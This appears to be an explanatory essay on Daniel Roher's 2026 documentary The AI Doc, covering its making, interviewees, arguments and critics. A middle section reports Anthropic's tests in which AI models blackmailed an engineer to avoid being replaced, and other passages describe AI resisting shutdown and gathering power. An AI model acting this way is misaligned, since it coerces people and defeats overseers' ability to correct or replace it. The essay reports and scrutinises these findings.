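# Daniel Roher's documentary The AI Doc and his "apocaloptimist" stance on AI

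## Who Daniel Roher is and how the film was made

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a 2026 documentary about artificial intelligence by the Canadian filmmakers Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. Roher, a father-to-be, asks AI executives, researchers and critics whether this is a good time to have a child. His view of AI drew attention because he had already won an Academy Award and had questioned the heads of three leading AI companies on camera. He calls himself an "apocaloptimist", his word for someone who takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously and believes people can still shape the outcome.

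A few terms recur in the debate around the film. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Much of the worry about this risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible because they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. Present-harm critics are researchers and journalists who focus more on the harms AI causes now, such as deepfakes, lost jobs and concentrated power, than on extinction.

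### Roher's earlier films

Roher was born in Toronto in 1993 and attended the Etobicoke School of the Arts. In Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting human*, he recalls that the teaching there felt like "a university education". His documentary *Once Were Brothers: Robbie Robertson and the Band* opened the Toronto International Film Festival in 2019. *Navalny* (2022), about the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, won the Oscar for best documentary feature in March 2023. He has since made *Blink* (2024), about a family who travel the world after life-altering news, and his first fiction film, the thriller *Tuner* (2025).

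In his earlier documentaries, Roher stays close to one person or family with a strong story and builds each film around their account. Robertson tells the history of the Band largely from his own point of view, and Navalny answers Roher's questions while investigating his own poisoning. Artificial intelligence had no such central figure, so the team eventually put Roher in that role.

### Who started the film

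In the film, Roher tells Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the project began when he was playing with an image generator and felt both terrified and impressed, according to Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. Broadcasters have also mostly introduced the film through Roher's personal story. According to the blurb for RadioWest's *Worried About AI?* (2026), he made it to work through his anxiety, and Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) dates the start of his work to when he was about to become a father.

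The film began with the producers Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang. They had made *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a science-fiction comedy that won seven Oscars on the night *Navalny* won best documentary. In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview with the distributor, Focus Features, Kwan says that "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" got in touch the week after the ceremony and asked what he and Wang knew about AI. Kwan doesn't name them, but Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and hostile critic of the film, identifies one as Tristan Harris. In a footnote to Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026), she writes that Harris approached the producers and that they settled on AI after watching a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Harris, one of the film's main interviewees, is a former Google employee who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology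 (CHT), a US nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology.

Her source is an episode of CHT's own podcast, which Harris hosts with Aza Raskin, another of the nonprofit's co-founders. The transcript, Center for Humane Technology's *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, makes the order of events fairly clear. Wang, who had listened to hundreds of hours of the podcast during the pandemic, made the first contact by writing to Raskin while *Everything Everywhere All at Once* was in cinemas. Wang, Kwan and a third Daniel or Dan from their circle then met Harris and Raskin, and they talked about technology and culture in general. Harris and Raskin made the second contact, not long after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Kwan reminded them that "you guys reached out to us", wanting to know how much he and Wang understood about AI. The men from Silicon Valley in Kwan's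 story asked the same question at about the same time, and they were almost certainly Harris and Raskin.

Kwan says that he and Wang decided to make a film themselves and did not yet know whether it would be a documentary or a drama, so Weiss-Blatt goes a little beyond the transcript when she makes the talk the reason for the choice of subject. The transcript does show that Kwan sent the talk to his friend Ted Tremper to recruit him, and Tremper became the producer in charge of the interviews. The gist of her footnote still holds, because in Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, Kwan credits Harris's warnings with opening his eyes.

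"The AI Dilemma" began with warnings from inside the industry. Harris recalls on the podcast *Making Sense* (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026) that friends at AI laboratories phoned him in January 2023 and told him that capabilities were about to jump and that the race between companies was out of control. He and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people in the field and turned the results into a presentation, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. Raskin says the two of them argued from then on that AI needed its own version of *The Day After*, the 1983 television film about nuclear war that left President Reagan depressed.

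Two people who helped start the film also appear in it as interviewees. Roher also talks to Randima Fernando, CHT's third co-founder (Center for Humane Technology, *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms*, 2026). Harris has no financial stake in the film's success, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday, but CHT has stayed involved. Its web page *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join its "Human Movement". The producers say that they made the editorial decisions and that CHT raised the subject and supplied an early way of looking at it.

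### The team and the interviews

Kwan and Wang had met the makers of *Navalny* on the awards circuit, and two of that film's producers, Diane Becker and Shane Boris, joined them. At the question session after the premiere, Roher said that his first answer to the producers had been "absolutely fucking not", because he had only just finished *Navalny*. They told him that the subject was too important to refuse. Silverstein (2026) reports in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* that even after he had started, Roher thought he had made "a grave mistake". This is slightly at odds with the story he tells Altman, though both can be true, since the producers' project suited a fear that Roher had.

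Roher then brought in Tyrell, a fellow Torontonian he had known slightly for years. Tyrell had made his name with short, handmade documentaries. The Academy shortlisted his autobiographical *My Dead Dad's Porno Tapes* for the 2019 awards, and it won the Canadian Screen Award for best short documentary, according to Sundance Collab's *Charlie Tyrell*. Roher did the interviews, while Tyrell shaped the material off camera with the rest of the team. At times a dozen people were directing, producing and editing at once. Roher told TheWrap that this was a pain but necessary, since no single director could have managed the film.

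The five producers had different concerns. Wang's interest in AI began with its environmental and social harms. Becker pushed to include women and a more diverse range of experts. Boris feared that AI would remove wisdom from human life, and Kwan wanted to know how people could get the future they want. Tremper, whose background is in comedy and journalism, had to listen to the other producers and the directors and find a film that could bring their concerns together.

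He began about three weeks after the Oscars by emailing more than 80 leading figures in AI. Six replied. Through them and many off-the-record conversations, he worked out who believed what and how the camps related to one another. Kwan calls the result a map. Tremper says he spoke to over a hundred people himself and found confidential sources, current or former employees, at each of the labs. The team held about 140 preliminary interviews and filmed more than 40 people, which produced about 3,300 pages of transcripts.

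The team asked every interviewee two questions. The first was what AI is, which technologists found surprisingly hard to answer. The second, asked at the end of the interview, was how the team could ruin a documentary about AI. Some interviewees warned against a killer-robot movie that focused only on the dangers. Others said the film would fail if it took the industry's claims seriously, because those claims were hype meant to raise share prices. Tremper learned from the answers roughly what each camp would object to.

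Access to the chief executives took longer. Most of them first said no, Roher told Toronto Life, and Tremper "just kept circling back". The team looked for anyone who might know an executive's chief of staff, or even their child's babysitter. Executives have no incentive to appear in a documentary whose message they cannot control, Kwan told Den of Geek, so the producers proposed an even-handed film that would include both the people most afraid of AI and the people most excited by it. A few of those they approached bristled at sharing the screen with the other side. Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI's present harms, agreed to take part because she thought Roher was trying to make sense of the talk around AI for his audience, but after seeing the film she concluded that he had not. The producers believed balance could help avoid political deadlock, but it also helped them secure interviews,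 which is relevant to judging how hard the film presses its most powerful guests.

Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat for interviews. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined. Reports differ on Elon Musk, who runs xAI. Silverstein says he also declined, while Fortune (2026) reports only that Roher tried to get both men without success. Roher says Musk agreed, then "ghosted us at the last minute", and Becker and Tremper tell the same story in The Business' *A human conversation with the producers of ‘The AI Doc’* (2026). The film therefore has no interviews with the two AI chiefs who also control large social networks. Roher has said that he would have asked them the same questions as the others, and that he was curious what Zuckerberg made of AI after the damage done by social media.

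The cinematographer Lowell Meyer says in Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc* that Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever each had only about an hour for their interviews. The crew could not go back to someone like Altman, so when the edit needed a transition they filmed Roher alone, asking a follow-up question or reacting to an answer. They also staged small recreations, such as Roher at his computer. These practices are not unusual in documentary, but they mean that the journey on screen is partly constructed in editing and that Roher's reactions are not always the ones he had in the moment.

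### A father's story, made by hand

On a video call, Roher proposed framing the film around fatherhood by telling the story through the baby he and his wife were expecting. He later attributed the idea to "an ADHD impulse" rather than careful thought. The producers immediately saw that one family's story would give the audience a single thread to follow. Kwan argued on the Center for Humane Technology podcast that a film about nuclear war has one obvious worst case to show, whereas AI touches so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies". He also liked the parallel between having a baby and humanity bringing something new and unknown into the world.

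Tyrell was also expecting his first child, and the two babies arrived a week apart. In POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis*, he says he had the same panics as Roher and is glad he had them off camera. His own argument for the frame was that many viewers would lose interest in 90 minutes of talking heads, and that the domestic scenes give them a break. But the frame also makes Roher both the film's co-director and its subject, a complication that Tyrell and the two editors discuss in No Film School's *The AI Doc Breakdown*.

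The same wish to keep people in view shaped the film's look. Roher draws and paints constantly, and the animators worked from his notebooks. When he has a panic attack while talking to his parents, for instance, the film cuts rapidly through his drawings. The animators also used puppets and stop-motion, in which objects are moved slightly between frames. The team deliberately kept AI out of its creative work, though it used ordinary digital tools such as Blender and After Effects, and Roher personally uses Anthropic's Claude for research. Tyrell wanted images that were the opposite of AI's, with "fingerprints on a puppet" and other small errors that he thinks audiences find warm. Meyer carried this idea into the interviews by leaving microphones, lights and clapperboards in shot. He lit one side of each speaker's face and left the other in shadow to suggest both hope and concern.

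### A subject that would not keep still

Harris recalled that the team had hoped to finish in nine months, while the Associated Press reported a goal of about a year. The film took between two and a half and three years. Becker told the AP that it was out of date "literally the minute we started making it". The image generators that Tyrell tried in September 2023 produced dreamlike or nightmarish pictures, sometimes with six-fingered hands, but such mistakes had become rare by the film's release. Early on, experts had told Roher to expect job losses and political fights over AI in warfare and surveillance within two years. He saw both in the news while he was still working on the film.

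The filmmakers chose to spend less time on what AI could do in any given month and more on why companies build it so fast. Tremper looked for material that would be as true in six years as in six months, which led him to the basic principles of how the technology works. Kwan wanted to cover the economic, political and ideological motives behind it. Wang came to see the central problem as the AI race, in which competition pushes companies and countries to release AI faster than they think is safe.

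There were good practical reasons for this choice, and it has probably helped the film age better than a survey of products would have. But it is also the frame Harris and Raskin brought to the producers in 2023. "The AI Dilemma" was based on the idea that anyone who knows an industry's incentives can predict roughly where it will end up, and Harris now says the only part of the AI story that matters is the race, which the film reaches in its third act. CHT's influence on the film is easier to see in this framing than in any single interview.

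Focus Features bought the worldwide rights in October 2024, with its parent company Universal handling distribution outside the United States. The film premiered on 27 January 2026 at the Sundance Film Festival in Park City, Utah, in the same theatre where *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary featuring Harris, had opened six years before. It reached US cinemas on 27 March 2026.

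## What the film argues and who speaks in it

The film runs for 104 minutes and follows Roher as he interviews several groups of people, each of which changes his mood. On the Center for Humane Technology podcast, Wang describes the order as "this is bad", then "it's good", then "it's both", after which Roher has to work out what anyone should do. He asks people in every camp his question about having a child.

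Roher starts with what AI is. Yoshua Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and Shane Legg, three leading researchers, explain that developers train models on more data than anyone could read in several lifetimes, according to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026). A language model practises predicting the next word until it has absorbed the patterns in the text. In doing so, it picks up skills that nobody programmed, such as arithmetic and research-grade chemistry (Chatfield, *Apocaloptimism*, 2026). Some interviewees therefore call the systems "grown". This means developers can see how a model behaves but can't fully explain why, according to *The AI Doc: Your Questions Answered* (2026), a viewers' guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a ban on frontier AI development.

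### The danger

Jeffrey Ladish, of the research group Palisade Research, explains why a machine could be dangerous without wishing anyone harm. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, and a system that is switched off can't reach its goal. A capable system might therefore gather power and resist shutdown whatever task its makers gave it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Movie Review*, gives the usual short version of this argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Researchers call the idea instrumental convergence.

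Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, says that making things smarter and more capable than people is unsafe, and that nobody needs a further argument to see it. He compares humanity to ants, which people don't hate but will still build a highway over. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, speaks of "abrupt extermination". He argues that people are unlikely to fare well if they share a planet with much smarter beings that want other things and don't care about them. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, is among those who warn that people may be unable to control systems that surpass them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks AI could become superhuman this decade.

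Ladish's argument assumes that AI systems will pursue goals persistently across many situations, which would make power useful to them. The film barely examines this assumption. It is an open question how far present training produces such systems, or whether people could catch and correct them in time.

Harris adds that he knows people working on AI risk who don't expect their children to reach high school. The remark drew audible reactions at a Sundance preview. It conveys how frightened some specialists are, but it is second-hand, and Harris doesn't give their reasons for expecting disaster so soon. Chatfield retells it in a stronger form, describing researchers who "casually admit" this about their own children.

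Roher panics and searches online for ways to survive off the grid, and when his parents ask about his work he answers, "We're making a movie about the end of the world," as Screen Daily's *The AI Doc Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* reports. After the first warnings, the film reveals that his wife, the filmmaker Caroline Lindy, is pregnant. Earlier cuts opened with expectant couples, but the editor Davis Coombe told Boris FX's *Art of the Cut* that the pregnancy was "a bomb that needed to drop later".

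### Did a model learn blackmail "on its own"?

The most concrete evidence in this part of the film is a story about an Anthropic experiment. In the clip transcribed by TubeScript, an AI in a simulated company reads the staff's emails, learns that it will be replaced and that the lead engineer is having an affair, and threatens to expose him. Roher asks whether anybody taught it to do that, and the speaker answers, "No, it learned to do that on its own." Techdirt identifies the speaker as Ladish.

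Anthropic described the test in May 2025, in the safety report for its model Claude Opus 4. The model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs even when the emails described a replacement that shared its values. A month later the company published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which researchers tested 16 models from several developers in similar situations. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent.

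Weiss-Blatt objects that the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts until blackmail became the default outcome. Anthropic concedes much of this in its own account, which says that the researchers deliberately left the model a choice between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that the company knew of no such case in real use. But nobody instructed the models to blackmail anyone, and some noted in their written reasoning that it was unethical before doing it. Ladish is right about that, but his answer is misleading because it omits that the test was built to make blackmail the obvious move. A video commentary, *When Will AI Models Blackmail You, and Why?*, is more careful, saying that models won't typically do this but that the report showed all of them could. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, almost never blackmailed anyone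 in these tests, though it also recognised more often that it was in a test.

### The promise

Lindy tells Roher to find hope. Roher then asks outright whether there is a way to be an optimist, so Mowshowitz is fair to call this second stage a quest to stop freaking out rather than a search for the truth.

Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, promises a "post-scarcity world" in which people move into space. Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist who posts online as Beff Jezos, says that people have always feared new technology and that the fear can be useful. Others foresee cures for disease, control of the climate, and brain chips by the 2030s. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, also mentions a personal tutor for every student and an AI doctor in every home. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, also speaks here and says society should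 decide what it wants the technology to do. MIRI objects that she assumes a mind more capable than ours would still do what people want.

The optimists and those who fear extinction disagree about whether to have children now. Most of those who fear extinction say no, or not yet. Mowshowitz says they speak only for themselves, but *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026) reports that Yudkowsky advises against bringing any more children into the world. The optimists say there has never been a better time. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) groups the chief executives with the optimists, but Dario Amodei is more guarded and tells Roher to do what he would have done anyway.

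These answers don't reliably show how dangerous someone thinks AI is, because Roher's question is also about what makes a life worth starting. Mowshowitz takes the risk of extinction very seriously but still sides with the optimists about having children. He thinks a child is better off living for whatever time it gets than never living at all.

The optimists' main argument is that technology helped before and will help again. Many earlier predictions of disaster failed, which is some reason to discount alarm. But those earlier technologies were tools, and Ladish and Leahy are worried about systems that pursue goals and could outthink the people in charge of them. We can infer little about such systems from the history of tools. One optimist goes further, arguing that the real question is whether humanity can survive without AGI, and mentions an asteroid strike. Comparing these risks would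 require some estimate of both, and he offers none. The economist Robin Hanson has pointed out that there are better arguments against expecting extinction. Mowshowitz agrees, and notes that nobody in the film makes them.

Harris and others in the first group accept most of the promised benefits, but Harris argues that benefits and harms aren't symmetrical. New cancer drugs don't prevent a biological attack, while such an attack could leave a society unable to benefit from the drugs. Roher, who has cheered up, has to take the danger seriously again.

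### Harms that have already arrived

The next group discourages him for different reasons. It includes the linguist Emily Bender, the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, and the journalist Karen Hao. This part of the film covers deepfakes, inequality, job losses and the resources that data centres consume. Silverstein also lists suicides linked to ChatGPT and apps that generate fake nudes. One interviewee says AI workers don't need sleep or breaks and "won't join a union". Bender says the debate itself can "exclude and dehumanize the people it is already impacting".

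She gets a single quotation, according to the education writer fitzyhistory in *The AI:Doc Should Be Required Viewing in Schools*. Gebru appears only briefly, and Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* faults the directors for not developing her view that AI is tied to a rise of "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao calls the pursuit of AGI "a faith-based idea", which challenges both the frightened and the hopeful speakers who appear before her. With so little screen time, her group mainly adds more harms to the film's list. Roher also doesn't interview Yann LeCun or Gary Marcus, two well-known sceptics about imminent AGI, or explore the view that AI is a normal technology that will spread gradually. This gap matters less than it might have a few years ago, since models can now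 finish programming tasks that take people hours or days, but viewers never hear the strongest case that the timelines are wrong.

Weiss-Blatt disputes three statements, one each by Ladish, Leahy and Hao. Hao warns that people near data centres are "literally at risk, potentially of running out of drinking water". Weiss-Blatt replies that Hao had to correct her book *Empire of AI* because a key figure on water was wrong by a factor of 4,500. The figure was for a data centre that Google planned in Chile, and the error came from confusing units. Weiss-Blatt also cites the Washington Post on Maricopa County, a dry part of Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons of water in a year. That was 0.1 per cent of the county's water and about 3 per cent of what its golf courses used. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion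 gallons in 2023 and projected that the largest sites could use 16 to 33 billion a year by 2028.

Based on these numbers, AI is not about to cause a general shortage of drinking water. A town with a small supply and a large new data centre could still have problems that a county average doesn't show, and Hao's claim, which she qualified with "potentially", allows for that. Her case on energy is stronger. She told Scientific American that Altman wants 250 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2033 for OpenAI alone, roughly 45 times New York City's average power use.

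### The AI race and the narrow path

After hearing two accounts of the future that both seem partly true, Roher asks why companies keep developing AI. Leahy says that several projects racing towards AGI at once is the worst possible situation. The film also includes the claim that whoever "sacrifices the most on safety to get ahead" will get there first. Chatfield attributes this line to Altman, which would be a startling admission and seems inconsistent with Altman's other answers.

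Harris frames the choice as a narrow path between two dangers. In the film's slang, the world can "let it rip" or "lock it up", as Common Sense Media notes. If companies release ever more powerful AI without limits, someone will misuse it catastrophically. If governments stop development altogether, humanity loses the benefits, and the halt fails anyway unless every country joins, China included. People should therefore look for a course between the two. (*A Narrow Path* is also the title of a proposal that Leahy backs, but he has called for a pause of 20 years, much closer to the full stop that Harris rejects.)

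Several steps in this argument are weak. The film asserts the danger of misuse more than it explains it. Mowshowitz would have added that if everyone has very capable AI, people must let it run their affairs to compete, so it ends up in charge even if no one misuses it.

The claim that the least careful company wins also depends on safety making a product less useful and on the rivals being nearly level. Mowshowitz doubts both. Customers often want a model that reliably does what they ask, and a company with a clear lead can give up some of it to do more testing. Still, testing takes time, and companies that fear being overtaken have a reason to do less of it.

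MIRI says that China's government has repeatedly called for international agreements on AI. The institute also thinks that other countries could verify a halt, since only a few firms make the specialised chips and a single company, ASML, makes one of the machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could track where the equipment goes. But calling for an agreement commits a government to little, and tracking new chips would do less about hardware already in use. So none of this proves that a deal is within reach, but the film treats one as nearly impossible without investigating it. Harris was more hopeful in October 2026, when he told Democracy Now! that the race changes once rivals fear losing together more than losing to each other.

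A full stop is also easier to argue against than the proposals people actually make. MIRI wants a long ban on smarter-than-human AI to buy time for research, which would still allow today's models and a later restart. Even if both extremes are bad, the middle may not be safe. If Yudkowsky is right, building the same uncontrollable system more slowly would lead to the same outcome.

Leahy says there is "more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on building a potentially world-ending AGI. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, because consumer protection, privacy, employment, competition and anti-discrimination law all cover AI. State attorneys general from both parties have also argued that existing laws cover AI, as did Lina Khan when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. There are now laws specifically for AI as well. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the developers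 of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Leahy's line is wrong, then, about the number of rules, but he has a better point about permission. A sandwich shop normally needs a permit and faces inspections, while no US federal law requires a company to get approval before it trains or releases a frontier model. Much of the law on Weiss-Blatt's list applies after someone has been harmed, which is little help against the kind of disaster Leahy has in mind.

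### What the chief executives say

Roher climbs an animated "Anxiety Mountain" to reach the people in charge. Three of the five men he approached took part. Their interviews appear late in the film partly by luck, because they took so long to arrange, but the editors also saw that an audience waiting for answers would want to hear from them by then.

Altman is soft-spoken and says that he isn't scared for a child to grow up with AI, though it unsettles him a little that his own child will never be smarter than AI. When Roher asks how the companies will limit the danger, Altman replies that a company builds a model, tests it carefully, releases it gradually, and takes the next step only after learning whether it is safe. He concedes that this isn't as "flashy" as a scientist finding a way to make AI perfectly safe. He also says that OpenAI can use its lead over competitors to be careful. He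 says the company has protocols for a model that goes rogue but doesn't describe them. Altman answers "That is impossible" when Roher wants to hear that everything will be fine.

Altman says in his interview that his child is due in March, and he became a father in 2025, so he was speaking more than a year before the film reached cinemas. His confidence in OpenAI's lead is now the most outdated part of the interview, and Mowshowitz thinks it was unfair to Anthropic even then.

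Gradual release is a sensible way to find early faults that engineers can fix. It works less well against the danger another interviewee warns of in the film's first stage, "the last mistake humans will ever get to make". MIRI argues that tests on today's model can't reliably predict how a far more capable one will behave in a situation nobody has seen before.

Dario Amodei tells Roher that "this train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will get "squished". He also says the companies need government help with coordination and safety. These statements are consistent if he means that no single company can halt the race but governments might. Hassabis agrees that coordination would have to be international, and returns to the benefits he hopes for. Neither reassures Roher or explains how such an agreement would begin.

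The film's largest omission is alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Mowshowitz can't recall hearing the word in it. Companies mostly rely on training in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the higher-rated ones. MIRI illustrates the difficulty with a machine trained to paint a house red. Even if it does so perfectly, its owner won't know whether it cares about red houses, wants approval or just likes bright colours, and each motive would lead to different behaviour in a new situation. OpenAI researchers wrote that methods relying on human supervision would not work for systems much smarter than people. The company set up a team to solve this problem and disbanded it after about ten months. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both appear in the film, so Roher could have asked them about it. Without this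 material, viewers can't judge whether Altman's plan is adequate or what a slower pace would be for.

### Two endings

After the executives speak, Roher tries to persuade himself that he can ignore the problem, and the film seems about to end hopefully, with babies. He rejects that ending and instead calls on viewers to contact their representatives and press for an international treaty, with a QR code that links to a website. According to TechRepublic, the film also calls for openness from companies, legal accountability and regulation that can adapt. Kwan says the last act also offers ways to engage with AI in everyday life.

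The Center for Humane Technology gives viewers a more detailed programme on its web page. Its seven principles include testing products before release, holding AI companies liable as other companies are, and refusing designs that imitate people. Only one of the seven calls for limits agreed between countries. Most would be worth having even if AI never came close to human intelligence, which makes them easier for a divided audience to support. They would do much less to reduce the risk of extinction that first frightened Roher.

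## What Roher means by "apocaloptimist"

Roher mostly recommends an outlook to the film's viewers, while the Center for Humane Technology recommends specific laws and design standards. He calls apocaloptimism "a worldview" in Engadget's *The AI Doc's director was "scared shitless" by AI*. He used the same word with Oprah Winfrey in The Oprah Podcast's *Oprah & Tech Leaders on What AI Means for Your Job*, and called it "a way of being".

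Roher gives his fullest definition in Toronto Life. He says people often describe AI as a technology that will either end the world or save it, and an apocaloptimist "refuses the binary". He calls apocaloptimism "the discipline of acknowledging awe and anxiety simultaneously". He also says that even if the technology is beyond people's control, they can still influence what it does to their lives.

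Roher's refusal of the binary is partly a warning against overconfidence. He told Winfrey to take it "with a grain of salt" when anyone says that AI will be the greatest thing since sliced bread, or that the world will end in five years. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the truth lies in the middle. Humanity either survives AI or it doesn't, and one of the confident camps may turn out to be right. People who refuse the binary can also disagree widely about the risk, since the stance is compatible with putting the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or at 60.

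Roher's mix of awe and anxiety is easier to accept. He finds Claude empowering, and he also thinks companies are releasing AI systems faster than people can absorb them. But a person can feel both emotions and still expect a disaster. Most of the people who frighten him in the film would agree with him, and Harris told Winfrey in the same programme that nobody can separate AI's promise from its peril.

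Roher differs from the pessimists mainly in his confidence that public pressure can change what companies do. According to Engadget, he thinks it is probably too late to stop AI entirely, but that people can limit the industry's worst impulses. When Winfrey asked how "regular people" could do that, he answered that millions of small contributions add up to a powerful force. He wants teachers, truck drivers, dentists and plumbers to set standards for how AI enters their own work. He says he was cynical about this at first and calls the change "the arc of my character".

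### An older word

The word "apocaloptimist" is almost certainly older than the film, although De Facto Film Reviews describes "apocaloptimism" as a term coined in it. An undated essay in New Philosopher uses it for a kind of environmentalist, and mentions a dispute between supporters of Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and supporters of bioengineering research. Extinction Rebellion's British branch gave up disruption as its main tactic at the start of 2023, so the essay probably dates from before then. In October 2024, more than a year before the film's premiere, the sociologist Dana Fisher gave a TED talk on how to be an "apocalyptic optimist" about the climate crisis, according to CECE, the American University research centre she directs. Roher doesn't claim to have invented "apocaloptimist" in his interviews with Toronto Life, Engadget or Winfrey.

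Roher uses the word differently from the essay in New Philosopher. The apocaloptimist in that essay helps clean up a polluted canal because it needs doing, without first asking whether her work will make any difference to the planet. The essay quotes the activist Derrick Jensen, who finds some comfort in how bad things are because "no matter where you look there is good work to be done". This kind of apocaloptimist doesn't need to expect success. Roher, however, says that collective action works, a factual claim that needs evidence.

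### Did criticism close Sora?

His main example is Sora, an OpenAI app that turned written descriptions into videos. Academics and advocacy groups warned that people would use it to make realistic deepfakes and nonconsensual images. On 24 March 2026, about six months after launching the app, OpenAI announced its closure. Roher told Engadget a week later that Sora had made people uncomfortable, "and good". He gave OpenAI a little credit for pulling back, "but only after public condemnation". He offered the case as an answer to cynics who think everyone is doomed.

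The reported reasons for Sora's closure have little to do with condemnation. In a farewell message printed in Hollywood Life's *Why Is Sora Shutting Down?* (2026), the Sora team thanks its users and gives no reason. OpenAI was working to simplify its range of products, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney, which had agreed to license its characters for use on Sora and take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, said that it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and "shift its priorities elsewhere", according to OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reports that Sora seemed to use a massive amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it, and that industry sources said it lagged behind competing models. It adds that OpenAI was in a hurry to make a profit or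 at least lose less money.

Criticism had an effect earlier. Users had made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI cracked down on videos of public figures after family estates and an actors' union protested. This supports Roher's view better than the closure does, because OPB links the new limits directly to the protests. But estates and unions have lawyers and bargaining power that worried filmgoers lack.

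Bad publicity may still have helped to close Sora, for instance by making the app less attractive to users or partners, but OpenAI was giving up a product that cost more than it seemed to be worth. Getting a company to withdraw a profitable model, or one it thought it needed to keep up with its rivals, would be a harder test of public pressure. Closing Sora presumably also freed computing power for OpenAI's other work, so it probably didn't slow the AI race.

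### "Always some apocalypse"

Roher's other argument comes from his family. When he breaks down in front of his parents in the film, they remind him that people have always faced some threat of apocalypse. He told Toronto Life that the Nazis deported his grandfather to Auschwitz when he was 14, and that he was the only one in his family to survive. His grandfather then came to Canada, fell in love and raised a family. Lindy says in a voice-over, "The world's always ending, but the world's always beginning too." Roher responds, "I choose to believe that."

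Roher's grandfather rebuilt a life after the worst had happened, and Roher exists because of it. This is a good reason to have a child in a frightening time.

The family story is a much weaker reason to expect humanity to survive AI. It was passed down by the one relative who lived, and the relatives who died had faced an apocalypse too. Human history has the same problem, because nobody would be left to record humanity's extinction. People will always look back on a past in which humanity survived, however close it came to dying out. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. A long record of survival is still some evidence about dangers that have existed throughout that time, such as asteroids, but it is much weaker evidence about a danger as new as AI.

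People also survived some earlier dangers partly because they were frightened enough to act. Raskin had this in mind when he called for an AI equivalent of *The Day After*. If he is right about the Cold War, the family's history lesson gives people more reason to campaign than to feel reassured.

### Film work and the three executives

Roher is gloomier about his own profession. He told POV that AI has hardly entered his daily life, apart from research. But he expects the film business to shrink, with fewer productions and less work for writers, cinematographers and directors. He says many people won't get to live their dreams "in a traditional sense". He doesn't suggest in that interview that collective action could prevent this, although an actors' union had helped win the limits on Sora.

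Roher wants viewers to understand what they are looking at when footage is AI-made. He thinks film-makers who pass it off as authentic should face the same disapproval as plagiarists. He is more open to AI images that are clearly labelled on screen and used for an artistic reason. Tyrell puts more weight on the market, and says that if audiences want stories AI can produce faster and more cheaply, someone will make them.

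Roher is also harsher about the AI executives in interviews than he is to their faces in the film. "They don't have clarity, they can't make you feel better," he told Engadget, adding that they don't know the answers themselves. When Toronto Life asked him which of them was the scariest, he chose Altman, whom he called "extraordinarily good at acting human" and a "genius communicator". He also thought Altman's views on how companies should release AI were "insufficient".

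Roher says Amodei talks about the industry as if it were a high school full of kids he likes and doesn't like. Roher prefers Hassabis, who struck him as "thoughtful, humble and curious", and finds Amodei less grounded. He wonders whether this is because Amodei has no children, then admits that he is being unfair. He is also inconsistent, since he found Altman the scariest even though Altman told him he was expecting a child.

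These are personal impressions, and in Altman's case they rest on an interview of about an hour. They are little evidence of how safely any of the three companies works. Only the complaint about Altman's approach to releasing AI concerns what a company does.

### From Sundance to October

At the Sundance premiere in January, the audience half laughed and half gasped when Altman said on screen that he wasn't scared. Silverstein contrasts Altman's ease with Roher and Tyrell's unease. In the spring interviews, Roher mostly described fear as his reason for starting the film, but he was still afraid. "This is really scary," he told Winfrey, and he said that anyone who isn't concerned isn't paying attention.

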